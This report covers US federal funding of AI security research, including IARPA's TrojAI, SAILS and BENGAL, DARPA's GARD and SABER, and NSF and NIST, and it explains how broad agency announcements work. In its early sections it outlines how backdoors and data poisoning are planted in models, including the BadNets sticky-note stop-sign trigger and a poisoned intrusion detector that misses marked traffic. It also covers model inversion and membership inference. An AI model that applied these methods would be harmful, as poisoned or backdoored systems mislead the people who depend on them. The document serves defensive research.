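# Government Funding of AI Security Research and the Use of Broad Agency Announcements to Gather Industry Input

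## What AI security research is and how research agencies pay for it

AI security research studies how people can corrupt, deceive or steal AI systems, or extract data from them, and how to stop such attacks. Companies, universities and non-profit laboratories do the work. In the United States, some of the money comes from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which belongs to the Pentagon, and the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), its counterpart for the intelligence agencies. Both agencies usually find researchers through a broad agency announcement (BAA), a public call for proposals that states a problem and leaves the approach to the proposer.

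AI security concerns attacks on AI models themselves. People often confuse it with the use of AI for cyber defence, such as using a model to spot an intruder's traffic on a network. One product can involve both. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the final report of IARPA's TrojAI program, describes an attacker who poisons the training data of an AI intrusion detector so that it misses any traffic carrying the attacker's hidden mark.

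Accidental failure is also a separate subject. If a self-driving car misreads a stop sign in fog, nobody has attacked it. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a catalogue of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) exclude such flaws, along with ordinary break-ins to the computers a model runs on, which they count as traditional cybersecurity. In practice, though, accidental flaws and security overlap somewhat. Reese and colleagues report that models often pick up weaknesses nobody planted, by learning a wrong shortcut such as "cows stand on grass", and that an attacker can potentially exploit these much like deliberate ones.

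### The main kinds of attack

The standard example in the field is an attack on a model that learns to recognise traffic signs from labelled pictures. NIST's *TrojAI* (2019) explains that an attacker with access to those pictures needs to add only a few stop signs with yellow squares on them, each labelled "speed limit sign". The model still learns to recognise ordinary signs correctly, but it also learns to classify a stop sign with a yellow square as a speed limit sign. Anyone can then make a car that relies on the model drive through a junction by putting a yellow sticky note on the stop sign.

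Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (*BadNets*, 2017) built such a model. Its accuracy on clean images fell by less than 1 percentage point, so a buyer who tested it on ordinary photographs would have seen nothing wrong. When they stuck a yellow Post-it on a real stop sign, the model classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. They then retrained a tampered model to recognise Swedish signs, as a customer might when adapting somebody else's model to a new task. The hidden behaviour partly survived, and accuracy was 25% worse on average when the trigger was in the picture.

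Agencies fund work on four main kinds of attack:

- A trojan, or backdoor, is hidden behaviour planted in a model that appears only when a chosen trigger is in the input. The sticky note is a trigger.
- Data poisoning is tampering with the examples from which a model learns. It is one way to plant a trojan (editing the model's internal numbers, its weights, is another), but an attacker can also poison data just to make the model work badly.
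- An adversarial input is an input that someone has altered to fool a model at the time of use, without touching its training. With the stop sign, the attacker would have to search for a sticker pattern that an honest model happens to misread.
- Extraction of private training data means questioning a finished model until it reveals things it learned from, such as somebody's medical record.

None of these has a general solution. Much of modern cryptography rests on formal proofs of security under stated conditions, but Vassilev and colleagues point out that no comparable proofs exist for widely used machine-learning methods. Engineers adopt most defences because they seem to work, and a new attack may break them. This is a major reason agencies organise the research around repeated testing.

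### How an agency program works

DARPA pays outsiders to do its research and runs no laboratories of its own, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021). In fiscal year 2020, industry did 62% of that research by value and universities did 18%. IARPA follows the model DARPA set, and both agencies call the outsiders they pay "performers".

The central figure is the program manager, an official who thinks up a research program, writes its goals and oversees the teams. Managers often come from universities or companies. DARPA's *What is a Program Manager?* gives their current term as two years, with a possible extension to four. Short terms are meant to create urgency and bring in a steady supply of people with new ideas. The Congressional Research Service reports complaints that turnover causes the agency to lose knowledge of past work,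 so that it may pay for the same work twice, and that managers recruit their successors from their own circles.

Programs also have an end date, commonly three to five years after the start. The manager sets milestones before work begins, and a team that misses them can lose its funding. Government Executive's *Intel Community Scientist Subjects Contracts to Frequent Review* (2017) reports that Jason Matheny, then IARPA's director, said his agency decided every six months whether to keep paying. Larger programs run in phases, each with its own measurable goals. TrojAI's first phase focused on detecting trojans, and a second phase added removing them.

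A separate test and evaluation team measures the results. In TrojAI, this team built AI models with and without trojans, and the performers' software had to tell them apart. A group that grades its own detector can unintentionally tune it to the examples it already has, so the team's independence matters a good deal. Testing is also expensive. Matheny put it at a quarter of IARPA's budget, and IARPA's *TrojAI* lists four testing organisations and four lead performers.

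The goals are supposed to be hard enough that researchers sometimes miss them. Matheny said that about 70% of IARPA's work ended in a successful transfer to an intelligence agency. He thought 50% would be healthier, because a higher rate meant that the agency was picking easy problems.

### Contracts, grants and the alternatives

Once an agency has chosen a team, it must pay the team through one of four types of legal agreement. A single BAA from DARPA can lead to any of them.

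Federal law distinguishes contracts, grants, and cooperative agreements by their purpose and by how involved the agency expects to be. Under the U.S. Code's *Using Procurement Contracts and Grant and Cooperative Agreements*, an agency uses a contract when it mainly wants to acquire goods or services for the government's own use. It uses a grant or cooperative agreement when it mainly wants to support work that serves a public purpose, choosing a cooperative agreement if it expects to be substantially involved and a grant if it doesn't.

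The fourth form is the other transaction. The U.S. Code lets the Defense Department fund research through transactions "other than contracts, cooperative agreements, and grants" but doesn't define them further. In practice, an other transaction is an agreement whose terms the two sides largely work out themselves, outside the government's purchasing regulations. Congress created the option to reach companies that could not or would not deal with those regulations.

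If DARPA wants a team to develop its idea for a trojan detector into software for the military, a contract is suitable. If the agency wants to advance the science in general, a grant lets a university group work on its own, while a cooperative agreement involves agency staff. A start-up that has never sold anything to the government might prefer an other transaction, since a contract comes with standard clauses and federal cost accounting standards, as DARPA's *Contracts Management* sets out.

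### Why governments pay when companies also do the research

Companies also study attacks on AI, so public funding needs a justification. One argument starts from developers' reliance on public datasets and on models that others have trained. Reese and colleagues consider it impractical for any single organisation to vet all of this material, and a company that worked out how to do so would collect only part of the benefit, because its competitors would gain too. This is the usual economic case for public research, and Matheny made a version of it in 2017 when he spoke of fields where "industry may lag if we don't invest".

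The government also owns systems that few others have reason to test. According to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), most demonstrations of attacks on AI took place in laboratories, where the researchers controlled the data and could see inside the model. It is much less clear how well the same attacks would work on a military drone in the field. Nathaniel Bastian, who manages DARPA's SABER program, says that nobody has a well-developed way of checking the AI-enabled battlefield systems already in use. SABER funds teams to attack such systems and find out how well the attacks work.

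Organizations outside a program can also use publicly funded results. TrojAI's test data is open to anyone. Kristopher Reese, TrojAI's program manager, told SIGNAL Media that the Alan Turing Institute in Britain, which was not part of the program, had used the data to develop a kind of firewall for AI models (*Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves ‘Massive Scientific Impact’*).

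However, AI developers now have strong reasons to pay for this research themselves. When IARPA announced TrojAI in early 2019, language models were mostly a research topic. Companies now sell models that read corporate databases, browse the web and run commands on a computer, and a developer whose model leaks a customer's files could lose that customer. The developer also controls the training, so it can fix problems at a stage that outside teams never see. Reese and colleagues, who ran the public program, urge organisations that use AI in critical roles to invest in their own security research, and Reese hopes for a commercial "antivirus" for models. If firms would do this research anyway, the government is paying for work that taxpayers could have had for free.

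The objection seems right for only some attacks. A company that runs a chatbot has a strong reason to stop strangers from extracting its training data. But a supplier that has planted a trojan in a model is very unlikely to pay for a trojan detector, and an honest supplier may not know that the data it downloaded was poisoned. In those cases the harm falls on the buyer, which is sometimes an intelligence agency. So the growth of private research seems like a reason for agencies to choose their problems more narrowly, rather than to stop.

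### The life of a program, from idea to final report

The stages below are the usual order, though agencies skip or merge some of them. TrojAI's dates give a sense of the pace.

1. A program manager develops an idea and has to defend it to the agency's leadership. *Frequently Asked Questions*, an archived guide for proposers, lists the questions a new program must answer, which include what is new about the approach, what difference success would make, what it will cost and what the "mid-term and final exams" will be. At DARPA the manager gets thirty minutes to present and another thirty to answer questions, according to a former manager's account in CRA's *Serving as a DARPA PM* (2021), from the Computing Research Association.

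2. The agency gives early notice. It may issue a request for information, which asks for facts or ideas and cannot lead directly to a contract, or hold a Proposers' Day, a meeting where possible proposers ask questions and look for partners. IARPA held TrojAI's on February 26, 2019.

3. Sometimes the agency publishes a draft BAA for comment. Nobody can submit a proposal in response to it yet.

4. The final BAA comes out, with the research goals, the selection criteria and the deadline. TrojAI's appeared on May 2, 2019.

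5. Teams write proposals. TrojAI gave them twelve weeks. SABER set an earlier deadline for short abstracts, about five weeks before full proposals were due. A former DARPA manager recalls in *The DARPA Model* that a call typically drew five to ten times as many submissions as the agency could fund, and regarded this as a problem, given how much work researchers put into proposals that failed.

6. Reviewers evaluate the proposals. Under *FAR Overhaul*, the revised text of the federal purchasing rulebook, they write a report on each one but do not have to rank it against the others, since two proposals may take quite different routes to the same goal. The agency then selects on technical merit, importance to its programs and the money available.

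7. The agency negotiates awards with the teams it has selected, and work begins. TrojAI started in 2020.

8. Performers build, and the test team measures what they have built, usually in several rounds. The results help decide who stays in. They can also feed into a longer program: IARPA planned TrojAI as a two-year effort and then extended it, as IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* (2024) recounts.

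9. The teams report. Federal rules oblige research contractors to deliver scientific and technical reports as a permanent record of the work, and an agency may also publish an account of the whole program. IARPA's final report on TrojAI carries the date January 23, 2026, almost seven years after the Proposers' Day.

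## The agencies that fund AI security research

IARPA, DARPA and the National Science Foundation (NSF) pay outside teams to study attacks on AI. NIST mostly measures how well technology works and helps write standards for it, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates advanced AI models. A research team looking for money can propose a trojan detector to DARPA, whereas CAISI asks Congress for money to examine models itself.

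### IARPA

IARPA, part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, serves intelligence analysts who want language models to summarise large amounts of foreign-language material quickly. According to IARPA's program page *BENGAL*, analysts can rely on such a tool only if it tracks the source of each claim, avoids errors, protects secrets, and still works when somebody has poisoned the material it reads. Companies that sell chatbots have similar worries, but a leak from an intelligence agency's model could expose an informant.

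IARPA's budget is secret. Congress puts the sums it approves for intelligence work in a classified annex, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Joint Explanatory Statement to Accompany the Intelligence Authorization Act*. The research is often much more open. In its TrojAI program, IARPA had the teams' results posted on a public leaderboard and made the test data public.

Other agencies sometimes run solicitations for IARPA. The Army Research Office, for example, issued the TrojAI announcement on its behalf, though IARPA chose the problem and set the goals. The office is part of the Army Research Laboratory and mainly funds basic science that might one day be useful to the Army, but it also handles awards for other agencies. This arrangement can confuse outsiders, because a paper on trojans may credit an Army contract when the money came from the intelligence budget.

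### SAILS: attacks on private training data

In December 2018 IARPA posted a draft announcement for Secure, Assured, Intelligent Learning Systems (SAILS), a program on the extraction of private training data. Intelligence Community News' *IARPA posts new BAA for SAILS program* reproduces the text, which focuses on two attacks. In model inversion, the attacker reconstructs some of the training data, such as a recognisable feature of somebody's face from a face-recognition model. In membership inference, the attacker works out whether a given person's data was in the training set. For example, if a hospital trained the model on patients with one disease, anyone who learns that a person's data is in the set also learns that person's diagnosis.

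*The 3 major security threats to AI* (Strout, 2019) reports a warning from Jason Matheny, IARPA's former director, that an agency that trains a model on classified data should protect the finished model at the highest classification of anything in that data. An intelligence agency that follows this advice can't easily share the model with colleagues who lack the clearance. A reliable defence against extracting the training data from a model would loosen that restriction.

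SAILS was going to be a 24-month competition with four six-month rounds, according to Route Fifty's *IARPA seeks to plug privacy holes in AI*. Teams would deliver software that defended models for speech, text and images. Some tests would assume an attacker who knew everything about the model and others an attacker who knew almost nothing. IARPA planned to test each defence against published attacks and compare it with the best existing defences. It also wanted the protected model to stay accurate and fast. The accuracy requirement is sensible because a defence could otherwise easily stop a model from leaking its training data by having it learn very little.

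IARPA asked for comments by January 31, 2019 and hoped to start work that November. It presented SAILS and TrojAI together at a Proposers' Day on February 26, which MeriTalk announced beforehand. In April, Biometric Update's *IARPA Expands Research on Protecting AI Systems from Tampering* (2019) reported that Stacey Dixon, who then ran IARPA, was planning a program to protect people whose photographs had trained face-recognition systems, with a draft announcement due later in the year. This sounds much like SAILS, but the SAILS draft had already been out for four months. IARPA may have meant to rewrite it, or the article may have mixed up two documents.

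I found no obvious public record of a final announcement, an award or a result for SAILS. IARPA released the final announcement for TrojAI, which shared a Proposers' Day with SAILS, within ten weeks. IARPA may have dropped SAILS, but it may also have run something similar without much publicity, so the missing records are only weak evidence that it was dropped.

### BENGAL: the weaknesses of language models

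IARPA's next AI security program came out of the excitement over ChatGPT. In the summer of 2023, the agency issued a request for information on the threats and vulnerabilities of large language models and ways to reduce them (Nextgov, *IARPA grapples with threats posed by generative AI*, 2023). It published a draft technical description on October 20, held a Proposers' Day four days later, and released the final announcement on November 17, with proposals due on February 9, 2024.

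IARPA calls its BENGAL program a "super seedling", meaning a short, early-stage effort that might lead to a larger program. The draft description, *Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL)* (2023), describes a twelve-month first phase in which each team would show that its idea worked in principle. Teams that did well could get another twelve months to build a demonstration.

BENGAL's teams design their own tests, whereas in TrojAI a separate team built the test models. An independent team then checks BENGAL's results, either by overseeing the tests at the researchers' site or by repeating them on its own computers. Los Alamos National Laboratory now does this checking. Letting teams design their own tests allows them to study very different problems within one program, but it also allows them to pick tests they expect to pass. IARPA tried to guard against this by requiring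 proposers to state numerical targets in advance and explain why these would be hard to reach. It also refused to consider any proposal without a test that others could repeat.

BENGAL covers three topics:

- Hallucinations are false or ungrounded statements that a language model produces. One way to prevent them is to allow only statements that a trusted document supports, but then the model can't draw reasonable inferences of its own, and drawing inferences is much of an analyst's job. IARPA wants methods that catch the bad guesses and keep the good ones.

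- Safe information flow is about secrets. A user might ask a model a series of harmless questions about a ship's food deliveries, crew leave and fuel orders, and work out from the answers when it will sail. IARPA wants software that notices when somebody is assembling a secret in this way. It also wants methods of "unlearning", which remove a particular document or person from a trained model without damaging the rest of what it knows. In the draft it ruled out filters that merely block the model's answers as a way of doing this.

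- Poisoned sources are texts that somebody has made misleading, perhaps on purpose. IARPA wants models that can judge how reliable a source is, work out what its author intended and still extract whatever is true in it.

The second and third topics are clearly AI security, but hallucinations mostly aren't, since a model can produce false statements without an attacker. BENGAL's budget isn't public, but only part of it should count as AI security funding.

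The first of the draft's four topics covered biases in a model's output that might mislead an analyst by suppressing relevant material, and ways to make models present opposing views of the same event. IARPA's current page omits this topic without giving a reason, although "bias" is still in the program's name. Steven Rieber has also replaced Tim McKinnon as program manager. McKinnon, who explained the program in IARPA's *Using BENGAL to Reveal Large Language Models’ Stripes* (2023), wanted something like an antivirus scan for language models.

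Accounts differ on when BENGAL began. Hansen, who covered a 2024 conference for MeriTalk, reported that IARPA had chosen its teams and that the two-year program had started that year. IARPA's own page, which should be more reliable, describes "a two-year effort beginning in 2026". If it is right, the work started nearly two years or more after the deadline for proposals. Language models changed greatly in that time, so a team that kept to its proposed plan would have been working on an outdated problem. The page names the teams as Carnegie Mellon University, Columbia University, IBM, the University of Pennsylvania and the University of Southern California, and lists no results so far.

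### DARPA

DARPA serves the armed forces. Matt Turek, deputy director of its Information Innovation Office, said in a talk that its core mission is to "prevent and create strategic surprise" (DefenseScoop, *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*, 2024). To do this, it funds technology well before anyone is ready to buy it. By 2024, about 70% of DARPA's programs involved AI, machine learning or autonomy, and the agency said it had spent more than $2 billion on one AI campaign since 2018.

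DARPA discloses a good deal more about its funding than IARPA does. The Pentagon's budget documents list yearly amounts for many DARPA programs, and DARPA posts notices of its awards.

### GARD: defences against deceptive inputs

In February 2019 DARPA published the broad agency announcement for Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), its main early program on AI security. At the time, defenders were losing to attackers. Researchers would publish a defence, others would publish an attack that got around it, and the attacks needed less and less knowledge of the model.

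DARPA's 2019 announcement, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)*, discusses adversarial training, a defence in which the developer generates altered images that fool the model and trains the model to classify them correctly. This can protect against every attack that changes an image by less than a set amount, however the attacker finds the change. But the protection depends on how the developer measures the change. A model that can cope with tiny changes to every pixel may still fail when somebody adds a small sticker, which changes a few pixels a great deal. The training was also slow.

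DARPA therefore asked for defences against broad classes of attack and excluded work that addressed only a single attack. It also wanted a theory of why models are vulnerable. DARPA planned 48 months of work in three phases, starting in December 2019. The tests would begin with one camera or microphone, move on to several, and finish with systems that combine different kinds of sensor data, such as sound and video. Each phase had to include at least one test in the physical world.

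DARPA planned to pay several teams to develop defences and one team to build the system for testing them. No organisation could do both, and a separate government evaluator would run the main tests. The scoring used four measurements of a model's accuracy:

- N is the accuracy when nobody is attacking.
- P is the accuracy under attack with no defence.
- B is the accuracy under attack with an existing defence.
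- M is the accuracy under attack with the new defence.

From these DARPA calculated two scores:

share of lost accuracy recovered = (M − P) / (N − P)

improvement over the existing defence = (M − P) / (B − P)

Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and an attack reduces this to 10%. An existing defence raises it to 30%, and a new one raises it to 70%. The new defence recovers 60 of the 80 lost percentage points, for a first score of 0.75, and three times as much as the existing defence, for a second score of 3. These scores would have met the second-phase targets for images, which were 0.7 and 2. By the end of the program, DARPA wanted a first score of more than 0.95, so the same model would have had to be right more than 86% of the time under attack.

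DARPA's final target on the second score was 100 for sound and video, but only 3 for images. A defence can hardly recover more accuracy than the attack removed, so a score of 100 is possible only if the existing defence recovers about 1% of the loss or less. DARPA evidently set the target so high because it thought existing defences for sound and video barely worked. The targets for images were probably more informative, since there was a serious defence to beat.

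Inventing new attacks was out of scope in GARD, so teams could use only those that researchers had already published. The testing team would add more as they appeared in the literature. Relying on published attacks made the results easier to compare, but it was also a weakness, because a real attacker would study the defence and design an attack to defeat it. A high score would have shown that a defence could stop known attacks, but the announcement itself described how quickly new attacks had overtaken earlier defences.

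DARPA also left out attacks that steal data or reconstruct it from a model. Two months earlier, IARPA had drafted SAILS specifically to deal with these attacks. If SAILS never started, these attacks may have had no dedicated program at either agency until BENGAL.

DARPA did not fix the size of GARD's awards in advance. Intel (2020) described its award as part of a four-year, "multimillion-dollar" effort with the Georgia Institute of Technology. The Pentagon requested $10 million for the whole program in fiscal year 2024 and nothing for 2025, because the work was ending.

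GARD produced several public tools. DARPA's *GARD* lists contributions from Two Six Technologies, IBM, MITRE, the University of Chicago and Google Research. The main tool is Armory, a virtual test range where researchers can repeatedly test a defence against known attacks under different conditions (DARPA, 2021). Armory relies on the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an existing library of attacks and defences that GARD's researchers developed further. GARD also produced a dataset for studying how well printed patches fool object detectors in the real world, and a collection of sample defences for self-study.

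Some of GARD's tools also went to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, which could adapt them for military use. Turek called the program's defences state-of-the-art, but DefenseScoop's account of his talk includes no scores, so it is hard to tell how close any team came to the 0.95 target. The general defence that DARPA asked for in 2019 does not seem to exist yet, judging by NIST's 2025 catalogue of attacks, and GARD's testing tools may well last longer than its defences.

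GARD was basic research, and attacks on military systems were explicitly outside it. DARPA's present program, SABER, takes up that part of the problem.

### The National Science Foundation

NSF is an independent agency that Congress founded in 1950 to promote the progress of science, and it has no military or intelligence customer. Its money goes largely to university researchers, who propose their own research questions and normally publish their results. In fiscal year 2024 it was the largest federal funder of university research in computer and information sciences, according to the House Science Committee's budget hearing briefing, *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026).

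It is unclear how much of NSF's funding concerns attacks on AI. NSF divides its budget by field and also lists a few agency-wide investments, including artificial intelligence and "Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace." A grant to study poisoned training data could reasonably be listed under either.

The administration asked for $4.0 billion for NSF in fiscal year 2027, which is $4.8 billion less than Congress provided for 2026. Congress decides what to spend, but a cut of more than half would probably leave academic researchers in AI security more dependent on DARPA and IARPA. Those agencies choose the problems they fund, so fewer researchers would be free to work on threats that program managers hadn't thought of.

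### NIST and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation

NIST, part of the Commerce Department, exists to help American industry compete by developing reliable measurements and standards. Its AI security work fits this role. It has published TrojAI's data and a catalogue of attacks, and in July 2026 it launched an AI Technology Evaluation, which grades models on data that is not available elsewhere (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Because the test data is private, developers can't train their models on it.

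CAISI is the part of NIST that deals most directly with advanced models. For fiscal year 2027, the administration requested about $16 million more for the centre, which would bring its budget to $27 million. Around $11 million of the increase would pay for evaluating American and foreign systems to find out what they can do, where they are vulnerable and whether they threaten national security. Another $5 million would go to research and to publishing evaluations of frontier models, with the stated aim of promoting AI that "protects free speech and American values". The House Science Committee's figures include 34 new staff positions for AI work.

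Only part of the $27 million is for AI security, and that part mostly pays for examining existing models. A company that wants to invent a new defence would have to seek funding elsewhere. CAISI may still influence what research gets funded, because a test that reveals a weakness gives a program manager a reason to fund a fix.

The request would increase AI funding while cutting NIST's overall budget by 54%. About two thirds of that cut comes from removing one-off projects that Congress had added for 2026, but most of the agency would still shrink.

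### A British comparison

Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests advanced models much as CAISI does, but it also gives grants to outside researchers. The government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in 2025. For defence, the Ministry of Defence has the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which employs its own scientists and also commissions work from companies and universities. British officials can start by asking those scientists what is technically possible, while DARPA depends on outsiders for that advice because it has no laboratories.

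### Programs under way in late 2026

BENGAL and SABER are the two main active AI security programs that began with a broad agency announcement. DARPA made at least two SABER awards on February 1, 2026. SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026) lists one to BAE Systems for $3,888,370, and GovContractFinder's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026) lists another for $4,699,075.

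| Program | Agency | Threat | Dates | Published sums | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAILS | IARPA | Extraction of private training data | Draft in December 2018; work planned for November 2019 to December 2021 | None | No sign that it started |
| TrojAI | IARPA | Trojans | Announcement in May 2019; work from 2020; final report in January 2026 | No public total | Finished |
| BENGAL | IARPA | Leaks of sensitive information, poisoned sources, hallucinations | Announcement in November 2023; two years from 2026, by IARPA's account | No public total | Running |
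| GARD | DARPA | Deceptive inputs and poisoned training data | Announcement in February 2019; planned for 48 months from December 2019 | $10 million requested for fiscal year 2024 | Finished |
| SABER | DARPA | Attacks on AI in military systems | Public launch in March 2025; awards in February 2026 | Awards of $3.9 million and $4.7 million | Running |

The list leaves out newer efforts that use other routes. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) describes a joint effort with NSF and CAISI on three subjects, one of which is robustness against attack. IARPA released five AI-focused programs in April under a new framework (IARPA, 2026). Later in the year it opened an online marketplace, which *How the IARPA Solutions Marketplace Will Change Acquisition* (Host, 2026) presents as a simpler way for the government to acquire new technology.

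### How much money goes to AI security

In a panel discussion at a conference in September 2019, Matheny estimated that less than one percent of AI research dealt with adversarial inputs, trojans and model inversion. People still repeat the figure, but it is out of date. It predates work on both TrojAI and GARD, and it came three years before ChatGPT. There seems to be no newer estimate.

Federal budgets have no separate line for AI security. The National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), the government's annual account of its computing research, puts the fiscal year 2026 request for AI research at $2.8 billion. Its description of that research includes security and resilience along with basic methods, collaboration between people and AI, datasets and standards. Cybersecurity and privacy have a separate category,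 as do robotics and autonomous systems, so an agency could report a program that protects a drone's vision system under any of several categories.

Even the total for AI depends on what one counts. Petersen (2026), in *New Report Shows Increasing Investments by Federal Government Entities*, describes a federal report that put the request for fiscal year 2024 at $3.1 billion. Of this, $1.9 billion was for projects mainly about AI, and $1.2 billion was for projects that used or studied AI but were mainly about something else. Leaving out the second group would make the total almost 40% smaller.

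IARPA takes part in the group of agencies behind the annual account, but it is not among those that report AI research there. The published total therefore seems to leave out IARPA's AI research, including TrojAI, one of the largest public efforts in the field. Private spending is even harder to measure. AI companies rarely say how much of their research goes to security, and people differ on whether making a model refuse dangerous requests counts as security, safety or ordinary product work.

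Few funding figures are public, but the $10 million for GARD was about 0.3% of the federal AI request for the same year, so three programs of that size would have brought the share to roughly one percent. TrojAI was also running, and NSF was funding an unknown number of grants, so the federal share in 2024 could have been above or below Matheny's one percent.

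## How a broad agency announcement works

TrojAI, GARD, BENGAL and SABER all began with a broad agency announcement (BAA). The rules for BAAs take up about a page of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for United States government purchasing. The government has been rewriting the FAR since 2025, so the BAA rule currently exists in two very similar versions, the older section 35.016 and the rewritten section 35.102. DARPA's contracting officers, the officials who sign its contracts, now have to use the rewritten version.

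### What an agency can buy

The rewritten section in *FAR Overhaul* lets an agency use a BAA to buy basic research, applied research, and development that isn't for a specific system or piece of hardware. The FAR defines applied research as efforts to exploit scientific discoveries or better techniques and to advance the state of the art. Development means using scientific knowledge to design or test a product that must meet set requirements.

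Finding out whether a trojan leaves traces in a model's weights is applied research. Building a scanner for one drone's target-recognition software is development for a specific system, so an agency normally couldn't buy it through a BAA, though the Pentagon has a wider rule. DAU's *Broad Agency Announcement*, a guide from the university that trains the Pentagon's buyers, also rules out using a BAA to buy products in quantity or hire advisers.

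An agency must also reasonably expect to receive meaningful proposals that take different technical or scientific approaches. AI security research usually meets this requirement easily because nobody knows which defences will work. If the agency wanted another thousand test models built by a known method, the proposals would differ mainly in price, and an ordinary contract competition would make more sense.

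### What the announcement must contain

Every BAA must contain four things:

- a description of the research the agency is interested in, whether for one program or across broad areas
- an explanation of how the agency will choose proposals, including the criteria, their relative importance and the method of evaluation
- the date when proposals are due
- clear instructions for preparing and submitting a proposal

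The rule doesn't require a budget, a test plan or numerical targets. GARD's scoring formulas, for example, were DARPA's own choice.

The agency must post the announcement on SAM.gov, the government's central website for contract notices, at least once a year. It may also advertise in scientific journals and on websites that likely proposers use. Agencies normally have to publish a separate notice for each contract they plan to award, but a broad agency announcement covers all the contracts that result from it.

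### How the agency chooses

Experts review and report on each proposal under the rule's "peer or scientific review" process. The rule doesn't specify who counts as a peer or how many reviewers a proposal needs. Selection depends on technical merit, importance to the agency's programs, and available funds, so a technically excellent proposal can fail because it addresses a problem outside those programs or because the money has run out. Contracting officers must also consider whether the costs are realistic and reasonable, but only "to the extent appropriate".

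Agencies turn these general grounds into more detailed criteria. DARPA's *Information Innovation Office (I2O) Office-Wide* (2025), an announcement from the office that handles much of its AI and cybersecurity research, has four, in descending order of importance:

1. Scientific and technical merit, which includes whether the approach is innovative and feasible, whether the team has the right expertise, and whether it has identified the main risks.
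2. Contribution to DARPA's mission.
3. Plans for making any software resilient, where this applies.
4. Realistic costs.

DARPA recognises that too much emphasis on cost could push teams to offer low-risk ideas and staff the work with junior people, and it discourages both. A team that cut its price by replacing its senior researchers could easily lose more on technical merit than it gained on cost.

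### Why this counts as full competition

Federal agencies generally have to award contracts through "full and open competition". A BAA qualifies even though reviewers don't have to compare the proposals with one another.

The older version of *Part 6*, the part of the FAR on competition, treats selection through a BAA as a competitive procedure if the announcement is general, includes the selection criteria and invites everyone capable of doing the work, and if experts review the proposals (paragraph 6.102(d)(2)). The process is competitive because the invitation is open and the same published criteria apply to every proposal.

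The rewritten paragraph requires only a general solicitation or BAA and an expert review, according to *FAR Part 6 Crosswalk*, a comparison of the old and new texts by the law firm Crowell & Moring. It no longer states that the agency must invite all capable proposers. This probably changes little, since the agency must still advertise the announcement publicly and explain its criteria.

Proposals still compete for money, because an agency can rarely fund more than a fraction of them. The rule leaves much of the choice among good proposals to the agency's view of what matters to its programs. This gives program managers a lot of freedom, and a losing team may find it hard to tell whether reviewers disliked its method or the manager wanted something else.

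### An example: three ways to detect a tampered model

Suppose an agency has $6 million and wants to detect AI models that somebody has tampered with. Three teams have ideas:

- The weights team looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights. Its method is fast and needs no sample inputs, but nobody has shown that it works on large models. It asks for $2 million.
- The trigger team searches for a small change to the input that makes the model give a wrong answer. This is slow, but it may recover the trigger itself, which an analyst can then examine. The team asks for $4 million.
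- The comparison team gives the same inputs to several models and looks for one that disagrees with the rest. It doesn't need to see inside the suspect model. It asks for $3 million.

Under a BAA, the agency describes the problem and may set a target, such as catching 90% of tampered models while wrongly flagging no more than 5% of clean ones. Each team proposes its own method, and reviewers write three separate reports. They find the weights method risky but original, the trigger method solid, and the comparison method sound. No reviewer thinks the comparison method's science is worse, but the agency rejects it because it can already see inside nearly all the models it uses, so the method's main advantage matters little. The agency funds the other two teams for $6 million, and a test team finds out which method works better.

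Under an ordinary request for proposals, the agency has to decide what it wants before hearing from anyone. It writes a single work statement requiring software that recovers triggers from image-recognition models at one model per hour. The trigger team can bid. The weights and comparison teams would have to offer a method they have no special skill in, or not bid. A large contractor that has delivered similar software might also bid, at $3 million.

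Reviewers can now compare the bids directly, because both are for the same job. The rules for ordinary research solicitations suggest criteria such as understanding of the work, quality of the approach, relevant experience, staff and facilities. Contracting officers must also consider management ability as appropriate. The award should go to the offer that best meets the requirement at a fair and reasonable cost. The large contractor might well win because its price is lower and its delivery record is better.

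With a request for proposals, the agency mainly rewards a team for doing a specified job reliably, while with a BAA it can reward a method it hadn't thought of. If recovering triggers doesn't work, the request for proposals leaves the agency with a well-made scanner that catches very little, whereas under the BAA it still has the weights team. But the BAA would be a poor choice if earlier research had shown that trigger recovery was the best method and the agency just needed working software.

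The distinction is less clear in practice, because an agency can also give credit for innovative ideas in an ordinary research solicitation and write a loose work statement. Koses (2025) notes in *FAR Class Deviation for FAR Part 35*, a memo to buyers at the General Services Administration (GSA), that the FAR rewrite removed the section on research work statements to give buyers more flexibility.

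A BAA is also open to everyone from the start. With an ordinary research solicitation, contracting officers are supposed to send it first to sources that seem technically qualified, judging partly by past performance and reputation. An unknown research group can ask for a copy, but it has to hear about the solicitation first.

### Announcements for one program and for a whole office

DARPA's *Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence (DICE)* (2026) is a BAA for a single program. DARPA wants groups of AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) to coordinate directly with one another instead of through a central planner. Security is only part of the program. The group should keep working when an attacker has taken over some of its agents.

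DARPA had divided the work before any proposals arrived. Some teams would develop ways for agents to coordinate, others ways to control each agent, and others would handle testing. The announcement also included measurements, a schedule and a list of things to deliver. DARPA held a Proposers' Day on May 29, 2026, posted the announcement on June 10 and set the proposal deadline for August 25, about eleven weeks later.

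The Information Innovation Office's announcement of November 28, 2025 was open for a year. Teams could submit proposals at any time until November 30, 2026, on any of four broad subjects:

- trustworthy AI for national security
- secure and resilient software
- offensive and defensive cybersecurity, and privacy
- the protection of information and the detection of attacks on it

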